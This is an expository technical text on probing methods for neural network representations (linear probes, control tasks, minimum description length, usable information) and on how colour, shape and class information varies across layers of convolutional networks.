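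Their results do apply to class curves. In one experiment, they probed a vision transformer before and after training it further on the dataset used for probing. When that dataset was unlike the model's original training data, class accuracy peaked in the middle layers before the further training, but rose all the way to the last layer afterwards. A class curve may therefore fall in the late layers simply because the model was trained for other categories. To compare models with 12 to 40 blocks, the researchers express depth as a percentage of the way from the first block to the last. On that scale, the two crossovers in the invented network lie at about 69% and 46%.

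To compare colour and shape, it is better to probe both properties at the same place in the network and then repeat the whole profile at another. Picking the best module for each property separately would be a mistake, because the crossover would then mix results from two places. A crossover that appears at only one of the two places probably reflects the measurement more than the network.

### Nearest neighbours and reconstruction

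A linear probe learns which directions in a representation matter for a property, whereas nearest-neighbour classification involves no training and only stores the representations of the labelled images. It gives a new image the most common label among the few stored images closest to it, so its accuracy depends on how much the property contributes to the distances between representations.

A linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier can give very different results on the same layer. Suppose a pooled layer has 512 standardised numbers, and one of them is +1 for red images and −1 for green ones. A linear probe can read the colour perfectly from that one number. A difference in colour adds only 4 to the squared distance between two images. If the other 511 numbers vary independently and normally, they add about 1,022, with a standard deviation of about 64, so the nearest neighbours of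 a red triangle will be almost as likely to be green as red. Nearest neighbours can also succeed where a linear probe fails, for example when red images form two clusters with the green ones between them.

As a network learns to separate its classes, class differences account for more of the distance between images. A nearest-neighbour curve for colour can therefore fall well before the linear curve. This would show that colour has become a minor part of the representation, but not that the network has discarded it.

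Reconstruction needs no labels at all. To measure how much of a layer's input a linear decoder could rebuild, Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch of that input, the size of the area that a filter covers, from each of 40,000 training images and 8,000 validation images. They scored the rebuilt patches by

*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

so that 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means that the decoder does no better than guessing the average patch.

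Four successive blocks of ResNet-50 show why this score follows compression more closely than depth. Each contains a convolution that turns patches of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs, and the scores are 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The second block scores highest because it has a simpler input to preserve. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the independent directions needed to capture 98% of the variance in each block's patches, then divided that count by the number of outputs. The ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6.

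The score is also relative to the layer's own input, not to the image, so a layer can score close to 1 by preserving an input that has already lost its colour. In versions of ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the last convolution scored 0.93 when the network had learned ten classes and 0.49 when it had learned a hundred. Replacing the trained weights with random ones gave almost the same average difference between the two networks, which suggests that the difference came from what the earlier layers had passed on.

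Training made a modest difference. In 10 of 13 networks, trained weights recovered less of the input on average than random weights did, but the largest average loss was about 0.10. Copying only how rarely each channel is active from the trained layers to the random ones lowered recovery in all 13 networks. The scores are lower bounds, since larger nonlinear decoders kept recovering more from layers that compress their input. Before testing these decoders, the researchers had required that recovery stop improving with decoder size in at least 80% of layers, but it did so in only 63%.

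We can't tell from a layer's score whether colour has survived there. A layer with a low score can still retain colour, and if colour accounts for 2% of the variance in a layer's input, the output could lose colour completely and still score 0.98. Testing for that loss requires a probe with colour labels.

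## Baselines and controls for probe accuracy

Belinkov asks whether a probe's score of 87.8% is high or low, and what a researcher should compare it with. One lower limit is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which the adjustment for chance already accounts for when labels are equally frequent. For an upper limit, researchers can train a separate network on the images themselves. If the shades of neighbouring colours overlap so much that this network names only 90% of them correctly, a layer whose probe scores 87.8% has kept nearly all the colour information in the images.

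Neither limit shows why the probe is accurate. The probe might be just as accurate on an untrained network, it may have memorised the labels, or it may be using shape to predict colour.

### The untrained network

An untrained network still carries colour information. Each filter in its first layer adds up red, green and blue values with its own random weights, so dozens of filters give dozens of different mixtures. Red and green ink then produce different averages, which a linear probe can usually tell apart. High probe accuracy for colour across layers may therefore be due more to the architecture than to training.

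Subtracting the untrained network's accuracy from the trained network's at each layer shows how training changed probe accuracy. At the last layer of the invented network, the adjusted accuracy was 0.4 for colour and 0.9 for shape. If the untrained version gives 0.7 and 0.2, the differences are −0.3 and +0.7, so training has made colour harder to read and shape much easier. Random weights differ from one draw to the next, so averaging the baseline over several untrained networks is safer.

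The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores measures the effect of training, not how much colour information is available for a shortcut. If colour scores 1 at the first layer both before and after training, the difference is 0, but the later layers still receive enough colour information for a shortcut.

A probe can be almost as accurate on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. A linear probe correctly identified the part of speech of 97.2% of words from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second. When Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but put an untrained network on top of them, the probe still reached 96.3%. Judging by the difference, the second layer would seem to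 have gained almost nothing from training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may do well on words because it recognises each word and has memorised its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this ability. In real tagging, with 45 tags, "run" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word occurred. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is

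selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most common way to limit what probes could learn, but it left this probe's selectivity at 4.1.

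Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer, 31.4 on the second and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise close to the input, which helps a probe on the first layer. The second layer's accuracy, though lower, may then come from a better representation of grammar, and its near tie with the untrained network may be misleading.

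*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can account for success on random labels. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The doubt about control tasks seems justified, because a random tag depends on the word, and the representation encodes the word. Hewitt and Liang's own explanation of the difference between layers relies on this. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily it can recognise the items it has to memorise.

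### A control task for images

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Images pose a similar problem, because a word recurs throughout a text while an image normally occurs once. If every image had its own random label, the control probe would always score at chance on new images.

Each combination of shape, texture and colour in Trifeature has many renderings, so a researcher could create a control task by assigning each combination one of ten labels at random. The control probe would train on some renderings of every combination and could correctly label the others only by memorising the assignments. For a fair comparison, the real probe needs the same split. Holding out whole combinations would not work, because nothing in the training data determines the random label of a new combination.

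In a stricter control, the researcher assigns ten labels to the hundred pairs of digit and colour so that each label occurs once with every digit and once with every colour, as in a Latin square. Neither the digit nor the colour alone then helps to predict the label. If a layer's vector is the sum of one vector for the digit and one for the colour, the best-fitting linear probe gives all ten labels equal probability and scores 10%, though a large nonlinear probe could learn all hundred pairs. If a linear probe scores above 10%, the layer must encode some pairs, such as a red 3, as something other than that sum.

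Sets of photographs rarely have the same mix of colours in every class, and a control from work on language models could help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether hidden states from successive positions in a model's written reasoning lead to success on a task. States from early positions lead to success more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between label and position but removes any other link between the labels and the states. All 50 probes at the layers in the main results did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For photographs, a researcher could shuffle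 the colour labels among images of the same class. A probe that still predicted colour above chance would be using the link between colour and class.

### Description length

A probe can reach the same accuracy on two layers but need far more training data on one of them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have a layer's representations of some images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a model, she needs log₂ *K* bits for each label if all *K* possible labels are equally likely. If she and Bob share a trained probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, she needs −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit when *p* is one half and almost zero when *p* is close to 1.

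The online code avoids having to send the probe itself. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels without a model. She and Bob each train an identical probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and move on to the following block. For *S* blocks, the total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*₍ᵢ₊₁₎ | *x*₍ᵢ₊₁₎, θᵢ), for *i* from 1 to *S* − 1

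where *y*₍ᵢ₊₁₎ and *x*₍ᵢ₊₁₎ are the labels and representations in block *i* + 1, and θᵢ are the probe's weights after training on the first *i* blocks. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes a version that updates the model after every label, but blocks need much less retraining.

In a hypothetical example, 800 images of ten equally common shapes are available for training a probe at each of two layers. Probes trained on all 800 reach 95% accuracy on test images at both layers.

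| Block | Images | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, bits | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.32 | 332 | 3.32 | 332 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Total | 800 | | 612 | | 1,352 |

Sending all the labels without a model would take 2,658 bits. A probe on layer A reduces this by a factor of 4.3, and a probe on layer B by a factor of 2.0. The probe can learn most of the shapes from a hundred examples at layer A but needs several hundred at layer B.

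Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a nonlinear probe. On ELMo's word vectors, below the first layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The description length, measured with an online code, was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits), as expected. Of the ten probe sizes tested, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a longer description length for the real tags. The ranking of ELMo's two trained layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their description lengths remained clearly different.

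Real tags took 96 kilobits to encode from the first of those layers and 115 from the second, so the first layer is better by code length, but the second is better by selectivity. Any quick way of predicting the label shortens the code, including recognising the word, which lowers selectivity. For colour, likewise, a short code doesn't show that the probe is using colour unless the images are balanced.

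When applying the code to depth profiles, it is better to compare compression factors than raw lengths, because without a model each label takes 5.32 bits for forty hues and 3.32 for ten shapes. The block sizes must also suit the size of the dataset. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, which was about 950 labels in their tagging experiment but would be only three of the 3,250 pictures of large letters.

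### Information and ease of access

Effort has no place in mutual information, the standard measure of how much a representation *R* contains about a property *Y*. It is

*I*(*Y*; *R*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the property, 3.32 bits for ten equally common shapes, and *H*(*Y* | *R*) is the uncertainty left after seeing *R* and doing unlimited computation. The data-processing inequality states that for any function *c*,

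*I*(*Y*; *R*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *c*(*R*))

Each layer is a function of the layer before it, so no layer can contain more information about shape than an earlier one. If probe accuracy for shape rises with depth, the cause must be something other than an increase in that information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that can increase. They choose a family *V* of classifiers that an observer may use, and measure how much the representation helps the best classifier in the family:

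*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) is the lowest average of −log₂ *p* that any classifier in *V* can reach, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the same quantity without access to *R*. If *V* contains every possible classifier, usable information equals mutual information. If *V* contains only linear probes, *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) is the lowest cross-entropy a linear probe can achieve. If this cross-entropy is 3.2 bits for shape at layer 1 and 0.5 bits at layer 5, usable information about shape rises from 0.1 to 2.8 bits, although mutual information cannot have risen.

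Xu and colleagues compare this with an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is nearly useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Similarly, a rising shape curve shows that the layers have made shape easier for a linear probe to access. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional form of the measure, which counts only usable information beyond what another variable provides. For coloured digits, this would measure how much a layer helps a probe that already has the colour to identify the digit.

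The inequality doesn't apply between pooled layers because the pooled output of layer 2 isn't a function of the pooled output of layer 1. Layer 2 is computed from the full grid of layer 1, before any averaging. The 6 and the 9 may have nearly the same averages at layer 1, but a filter at layer 2 can respond to a loop with a stroke above it. Only the 6 has this, so the filter's average output separates the two digits. Pooled information about shape has risen, although the full layers obey the inequality. Probe accuracy on pooled features may therefore rise both because information is easier to access and because averaging had removed some of it at the earlier layer. The class token of a vision transformer is similar, since each block adds information from the patches to it.

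### Simple probes and the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Their argument starts from the inequality

*I*(*Y*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − (cross-entropy of the probe)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, it is not a mistake for a probe to "learn the task", because a representation contains the information exactly when the task can be learned from it. Pimentel and colleagues also object that a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, so maximising selectivity favours probes with a poor memory, even though memory is part of knowing a language.

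If no two sentences receive the same vectors, the vectors contain as much information about grammar as the sentences do, so a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. Similarly, if no two images produce the same activations at any layer, a perfect probe would identify colour equally well from the pixels and from every layer.

A trained probe can underestimate the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and compared BERT, a language model, with simple word vectors in eleven languages. In six of them, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT, although under their assumptions BERT's representations contain at least as much. They attribute this to limited training data. Even their best probes' results therefore depended partly on how easy the property was to learn, and they end the paper by calling for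 a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

The right probe depends on the claim. To argue that colour is absent from a layer, a researcher should try the strongest probe available, because the rest of the network is nonlinear and could use colour that a linear probe misses. If this probe succeeds, that means little, since it could also find colour in the pixels. A simple probe with a control task is better evidence that a layer has made shape easy to read. At the last layer of most image classifiers, a linear probe is natural because the network's own classifier is linear. Belinkov reports a later proposal to plot accuracy against complexity for a range of probes, which avoids having to choose one.

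### Probes trained on correlated properties

A probe for colour may use shape even when colour alone would give perfect accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty, the two-label form of the softmax probe, approaches the maximum-margin solution if it trains long enough on separable data.

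A layer with two numbers per image is enough to illustrate the argument. The colour number is positive for red and negative for green. Its magnitude is 1 for pale ink and 3 for vivid ink. The shape number is +1 for the digit 3 and −1 for the digit 7. Every pale 3 is red and every pale 7 is green, while vivid digits come in both colours.

A classifier that uses only colour gets every image right, and the pale images are closest to its boundary, at a distance of 1. If the classifier instead gives colour and shape equal weight, a pale red 3 lies (1 + 1)/√2 from the boundary and a vivid red 7 lies (3 − 1)/√2 from it, both about 1.41. This classifier also makes no errors on the training images and has a larger margin, so training favours it. A correlation between colour and shape among the pale images is therefore enough to tilt the probe, even if the vivid images are perfectly balanced. The tilted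 probe gives a pale red 7 a score of exactly 0, so it cannot tell whether the image is red or green.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when the probed property is missing. They trained a network to detect number words, using only sentences of the same length, so the network had no reason to encode length. They then trained probes for length on sentences in which number words and length were correlated to varying degrees. With no correlation, the probes were right about 50% of the time, which is chance. Their accuracy rose as the correlation increased, although the network's representations had not gained any information about length. The same happened in a network trained to recognise contradictions and probed for negation words. Ravichander and colleagues' results on tense show that a network may still encode a property that was held constant in training. However, the chance-level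 accuracy at zero correlation supports the claim that length and negation were missing from these networks, at least in a linearly readable form.

Balanced images are the best remedy. Where they are unavailable, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score based on the unusual combinations:

ψ = |1 − *A*/*A*\*|

where *A* is the probe's accuracy on those combinations and *A*\* is that of a clean probe, trained on examples with only one value of the other property. If a colour probe is right on 60% of the unusual digits and a probe trained only on 3s is right on 90%, ψ is 0.33. The same tilt causes trouble for attempts to erase colour along the direction a probe has found, because the erasure removes some shape too.

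### Testing a colour probe on new shapes

Low accuracy can be as misleading as high accuracy. Suppose that one channel of a layer responds to red corners and another to red curves. A colour probe trained on squares and triangles gives weight to the corner channel. It then fails on circles, even though the curve channel indicates their colour. A probe can also fail on new shapes because pooling mixes colour with the area the shape covers, so a thin star may fall on the wrong side of the probe's boundary.

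To separate these cases from a real loss of colour, a researcher can train a colour probe on seven of Trifeature's ten shapes, then test it on new renderings of those seven and on the three held-out shapes. The researcher then trains a second probe on the three held-out shapes and tests it on new renderings of them. Accuracies of 98%, 55% and 97%, in that order, would mean that the layer contains colour for all ten shapes but has no single linear code for it that works across them. If the second probe also reached only 55%, the layer would have less linearly readable colour for the three held-out shapes. The result may depend on which shapes are held out, so the researcher should repeat the test with different sets.

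Holding out a whole shape is a harder test than holding out colour-shape pairs. A probe trained without red circles can still learn from green ones how circles affect the layer, but not if every circle is held out. Accuracy on both familiar and new shapes matters for studying shortcuts. A network can use colour as a shortcut on the digits it was trained on even if it encodes colour differently for each digit, but a code shared across shapes would make it easier for the shortcut to carry over to unfamiliar ones.

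| Doubt | Control | Result that supports the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture exposes colour without training | Untrained baseline | Random weights give a similar curve |
| The probe has memorised the labels | Control task | Accuracy on random labels is also high |
| Equal accuracy hides unequal effort | Online code | One layer needs a much longer code |
| Averaging has removed the property | Probe on the full layer | Accuracy is higher before averaging |
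| The probe uses a correlated property | Balanced images | Accuracy falls on unusual combinations |
| The colour probe works only on familiar shapes | Held-out shapes, with a second probe trained on them | The first probe fails and the second succeeds |

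## Depth profiles in convolutional networks

Most of the direct evidence on colour and shape comes from convolutional networks introduced between 2012 and 2015. AlexNet, the oldest and simplest, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. VGG and GoogLeNet followed in 2014 and ResNet-50 in 2015. The studies described here appeared between 2016 and 2022, and none applied all the controls in the table above. Their results may not hold for current networks.

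### Class identity

Alain and Bengio measured the class curve of a ResNet-50 fully trained on ImageNet. For each of its 16 blocks, they averaged the output over all positions and trained a linear probe on the result to assign each image to one of the 1,000 classes. The table gives the probes' accuracy on validation images at the input and at the first and last block of each stage. The number of channels doubles from one stage to the next.

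| Place in ResNet-50 | Channels | Accuracy of class probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 6% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 12% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 13% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 24% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 23% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 49% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 59% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 69% |

Accuracy fell only once in 16 blocks, by one point, and about two thirds of the total gain came in the second half of the network. The largest gain came between blocks 13 and 14, where the number of channels doubles, giving the probe twice as many inputs. The extra inputs are probably not the main reason for this gain, since the doubling between blocks 7 and 8 brought none. Alain and Bengio report the same steady rise for Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet.

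The training loss depends directly only on the network's final output, so Alain and Bengio describe any linear separability in the intermediate layers as a by-product. Some of this separability appears without training. In a small network for grey digits, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, a class probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. The biggest improvement came at the first step that sets negative values to zero. Shape determines the class of a grey digit, so the shape curve can rise even in an untrained network. The ResNet-50 measurements come only from a trained network, so they don't show how much of the rise is due to training.

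They also don't show what the class probes rely on. If the researchers averaged the input as they did the blocks, the first probe had only a photograph's mean red, green and blue values, yet it was right about ten times as often as guessing. Colour therefore seems to help slightly to tell ImageNet classes apart.

### Networks trained on a single feature

Hermann and Lampinen avoided the ambiguity of a class curve by training each network to classify one feature while the others varied independently. They trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on shape, texture or colour, using the uncorrelated Trifeature images, and then probed every network for all three features. With seven values per feature, chance accuracy is 14.3%. They probed only the upper layers, so their results cover only the end of a depth profile. These were the last convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers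 in AlexNet, and the last block's output before and after averaging in ResNet-50.

In the untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Probes classified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, so even dozens of layers of random filters do not by themselves make colour hard to decode. Information about form was preserved less well, especially in ResNet-50. For the large letters made of small ones, probes on the untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the large and small letters each with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 25% for ResNet-50.

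Training raised the accuracy for the target feature wherever there was room for improvement, and the target was easy to read from every layer the researchers probed. Other features, such as colour in a network trained on shape, became harder to read than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. Colour accuracy was already 100% in the last convolutional layer before training, so the comparison with the untrained network can show a loss more easily than a gain.

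In AlexNet, the features that the network was not trained on were easiest to read at the last convolutional layer and became harder to read through the fully connected ones. At least part of this decline is due to the architecture, so it does not by itself show that AlexNet starts to discard colour at this depth. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the fully connected layers in proportion to the number of classes, from the usual 4,096 units to 29, so the first of these layers had to compress the 9,216 outputs of the last convolutional layer by a factor of more than 300. Accuracy for all three features fell there in the untrained network too. Hermann and Lampinen mention the effect of width as a question for later work.

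The narrow layers cannot explain the whole loss, because ResNet-50 has no such bottleneck (2,048 values remain after averaging) and training still made the features it did not target harder to decode. The comparison has a small flaw, in that the researchers normalised the pixel values when they probed trained networks but not untrained ones.

They also compared whole representations without labels, using representational similarity analysis. For each network, they tabulated how differently a layer responded to the two images in every pair, then correlated the tables from different networks. Pairs of networks trained on shape had an average correlation of 0.62, as did pairs of untrained networks. A network trained on one feature resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on another feature. If training had left most of the original representation unchanged, the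 networks trained on shape and on colour should have stayed fairly similar to each other. However, either a weaker colour signal or a stronger shape signal could have made them differ, and this measure cannot distinguish between the two.

### Shape and texture after training on photographs

Networks trained on ImageNet learn to classify objects whose shape, texture and colour go together. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, probed such networks with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a knife with elephant skin. The 1,200 images combine 16 shape classes with 16 texture classes, so chance accuracy is 6.25%.

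The table compares the linear probes with the networks' own classifications of images of this kind. To get these classifications, the researchers added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes in each of the 16 categories. The probes used AlexNet's last convolutional layer and the output of ResNet-50's last block before averaging.

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape probe | 77.9% | 66.2% |
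| Texture probe | 65.6% | 80.9% |
| Network's answer matches the shape | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| Network's answer matches the texture | 32.1% | 41.1% |

AlexNet classified images by texture more often than by shape, even though shape was easier to read from its last convolutional layer. Someone who saw only the probe results would have guessed the wrong preference. The gap between 77.9% and 19.3% exaggerates how much shape information the network leaves unused, because the probes were trained on these odd images while the network's own classifier was trained only on photographs. Texture probes were also far more accurate than the networks' own answers. The difference in training less easily explains why the order of shape and texture in AlexNet's answers was the reverse of the order in the probe results.

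Shape was easier to read than texture throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers, though texture became easier to read with depth. In the fully connected layers, texture continued to get easier to read, while shape got harder. Shape also became harder to read in ResNet-50 after the averaging step. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. A simpler description for ResNet-50 is that the averaging step, which has no trained weights, always erases the position of every pattern.

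The same study also compared images with their five nearest neighbours. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where a linear probe had decoded shape with 77.9% accuracy, the neighbours mostly shared neither the image's shape nor its texture in 75.8% of cases. In the layer before the classifier of a slightly different ResNet-50, they mostly shared the texture in 60.5% of cases and the shape in only 4.3%. Shape evidently contributes little to the distances between images in these layers, even where a linear probe can decode it.

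Hermann and colleagues did not probe for colour. Their images came from an earlier study by Geirhos and colleagues, who made them by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another and usually carries over the colours along with the pattern. The texture curve may therefore partly reflect colour, in which case probe accuracy for colour would be rising through AlexNet rather than falling. Separating colour from texture would require a version of the images with independently chosen colours.

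### Shape and category

Class identity could become easier to read in late layers only because shape does. Zeman and colleagues tested this directly with grey images in which shape and category vary separately. They asked people to arrange the images once by similarity of shape and once by similarity of meaning. They then correlated both arrangements with the similarities between each layer's responses to the images in four networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet.

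For the 54 images in six categories, the first layers of the networks already matched the arrangement by shape, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.36. The correlation with category stayed close to chance through most of each network and rose only in the last few layers, to between 0.24 and 0.37. Shape and category were unrelated in these images, so recognising the categories by shape alone could not have produced the late rise.

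Whether the category curve or the shape curve is higher at the last layer depends on the network and the pictures. For the 54 images, category ended above shape in every network except CaffeNet. A second set had 32 images, half of animals and half of objects, each either elongated or rounded. For these, category ended above shape only in VGG-19. The heights of the curves are not strictly comparable, since people's judgements of shape and of meaning may not be equally consistent. A crossover between shape and category seems about as fragile as one between colour and shape when the palette changes.

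These results make it hard to justify a single "shape or class" curve for photographs, because shape is present in every layer and category appears only in the later ones.

### Colour that depends on the object

Taylor and Xu studied how five networks trained on ImageNet represent colour: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which is modelled on the primate visual system. They sampled six to nine layers of each, from the first convolution to the final classification. For each of 50 objects, shown in 12 colours, they compared a layer's responses to every pair of colours. They call the resulting 66 similarities the object's colour space, and they measured how well the colour spaces of different objects agree.

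Suppose a layer's response is the sum of one vector for the object and one for its colour. The difference between the responses to a red hat and a green hat is then the same as the difference between the responses to a red necklace and a green necklace. If similarity is measured by distance, every object has the same colour space, and any two colour spaces have a correlation of 1. A lower correlation means that the layer's response to colour depends on the object.

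The average correlation was above 0.98 in the first layers of all five networks and fell from the middle layers onwards. The fall also occurred with the flat silhouettes and even with plain coloured bars that differed only in orientation. The correlation fell far less in versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights, averaged over 100 draws each.

Taylor and Xu tested whether training has this effect because of familiar pairings, such as yellow bananas. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which breaks the usual link between objects and their colours. The correlation between colour spaces fell at least as steeply as with ordinary pictures. Training a network to recognise objects therefore seems to tie colour and form together even when the colours are uninformative.

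A linear colour probe can lose accuracy when a layer keeps all the colour information but encodes it nonlinearly. For example, suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is +1 for a red 3 or a green 7, and −1 for a green 3 or a red 7. The second is +1 for any 3 and −1 for any 7. If all four kinds of digit are equally common, the best-fitting linear probe gives red and green equal probability and is right half the time, a chance-adjusted accuracy of 0. But the product of the two numbers is +1 for red and −1 for green, so the colour is still fully present. Later layers could recover it because they are nonlinear.

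A milder kind of interaction makes a probe fail only on unfamiliar shapes. This can happen when separate channels respond to red corners and red curves. Either kind of interaction may explain part of the drop in colour accuracy that Hermann and Lampinen found after training. The milder kind could do so only if they tested their probes on held-out shapes, as they did their networks. Probes trained on the held-out shapes, or nonlinear probes, would show how much of the drop these interactions explain.

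Taylor and Xu also measured the distance between a layer's representations of the same object in different colours. The average distance was above zero in every layer of every network, including the classification layer. It grew through most of AlexNet, shrank through VGG-19, and showed no clear trend in the other three networks. The untrained networks had smaller distances than the trained ones at every layer, and their distances shrank with depth. Taylor and Xu infer that training on object recognition helps a network retain colour.

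That can be true even though training on shape or texture was found to make colour harder to read, because distance and decodability are different properties. These networks add no noise to their responses, so a probe can read a tiny difference between red and green perfectly as long as the difference is the same for every object. Random weights appear to produce small but consistent differences, and training appears to produce larger ones that vary with the object. The training tasks also differed. Colour was useless to a network trained to classify shapes in Trifeature, but it is of some use for recognising bananas and fire engines in photographs.

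High agreement between colour spaces does not guarantee that a colour probe will work on new objects. In the first layer, a hat and a necklace activate different positions, so a probe on the full grid may detect red only where the hats are. It would then miss a red necklace even if the two objects had identical colour spaces. The correlation measures whether the colours keep the same arrangement, but a probe works on new objects only if the colours also lie in the same directions.

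### A network trained to name colours

If colour fades because the task doesn't need it, a network trained to identify colour should show a different profile. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to name the surface colour of an object floating in a simulated room. They used 2,115 object shapes, 279 kinds of natural light and 1,600 colours from the Munsell system, which orders colours by hue, lightness and strength. Changing the light often shifted the colour of an object's pixels by more than the gap between neighbouring Munsell colours, so the networks had to take the surroundings into account.

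The main network, DeepCC, had three convolutional and two fully connected layers. It named the exact colour of 76% of the validation images, while guessing would be right on fewer than one in a thousand. Flachot and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer for the same task and scored it by a colour constancy index:

index = 1 − (error in the chosen colour) / (shift caused by the light)

An index of 1 means that the probe's output matches the true surface colour, and an index near 0 means that it is not corrected for the lighting. The index rose almost linearly from the first layer to the last, so surface colour is easiest to read in the late layers. This is consistent with ink colour being readable early in the digits, because their lighting never changes and the pixel values alone give the answer. A claim about the depth at which colour is readable has to specify surface colour or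 ink colour.

For each layer, the researchers placed 330 of the colours in three dimensions according to how similarly the layer responded to them, then fitted this arrangement to the Munsell coordinates. The fit explained 63% of the variance at the first convolutional layer and 91% at the first fully connected layer, then fell at the last layer before the classifier. With random weights, the fit got worse with depth. The training labels treated all 1,600 colours as unrelated classes, so they contained no information about which colours were similar.

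A network can name colours well without this orderly arrangement. Flachot and colleagues trained ResNet-50, VGG-11 and MobileNet on the same images. All three named the colours more accurately than DeepCC, but the fit to the Munsell coordinates explained no more than 53% of the variance in any of their layers. A network can therefore hold very precise colour information in an arrangement that looks little like human colour perception. *Beyond Color Geometry* found that the arrangement of colours became less human-like towards the output of most networks, but this is weak evidence that those networks discard colour.

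### Weakened but still present

If these networks discarded colour at some depth, colour probes should fall to chance there and stay at chance in all later layers. Hermann and Lampinen found that probes could decode colour above chance in the last layers of networks whose tasks did not require it, and Taylor and Xu found differences between colours right up to the classification layer. The evidence favours the view that colour persists, but later layers change the colour signal as well as the representation around it. Training on shape or texture made colour harder for a linear probe to read than it was with random weights.

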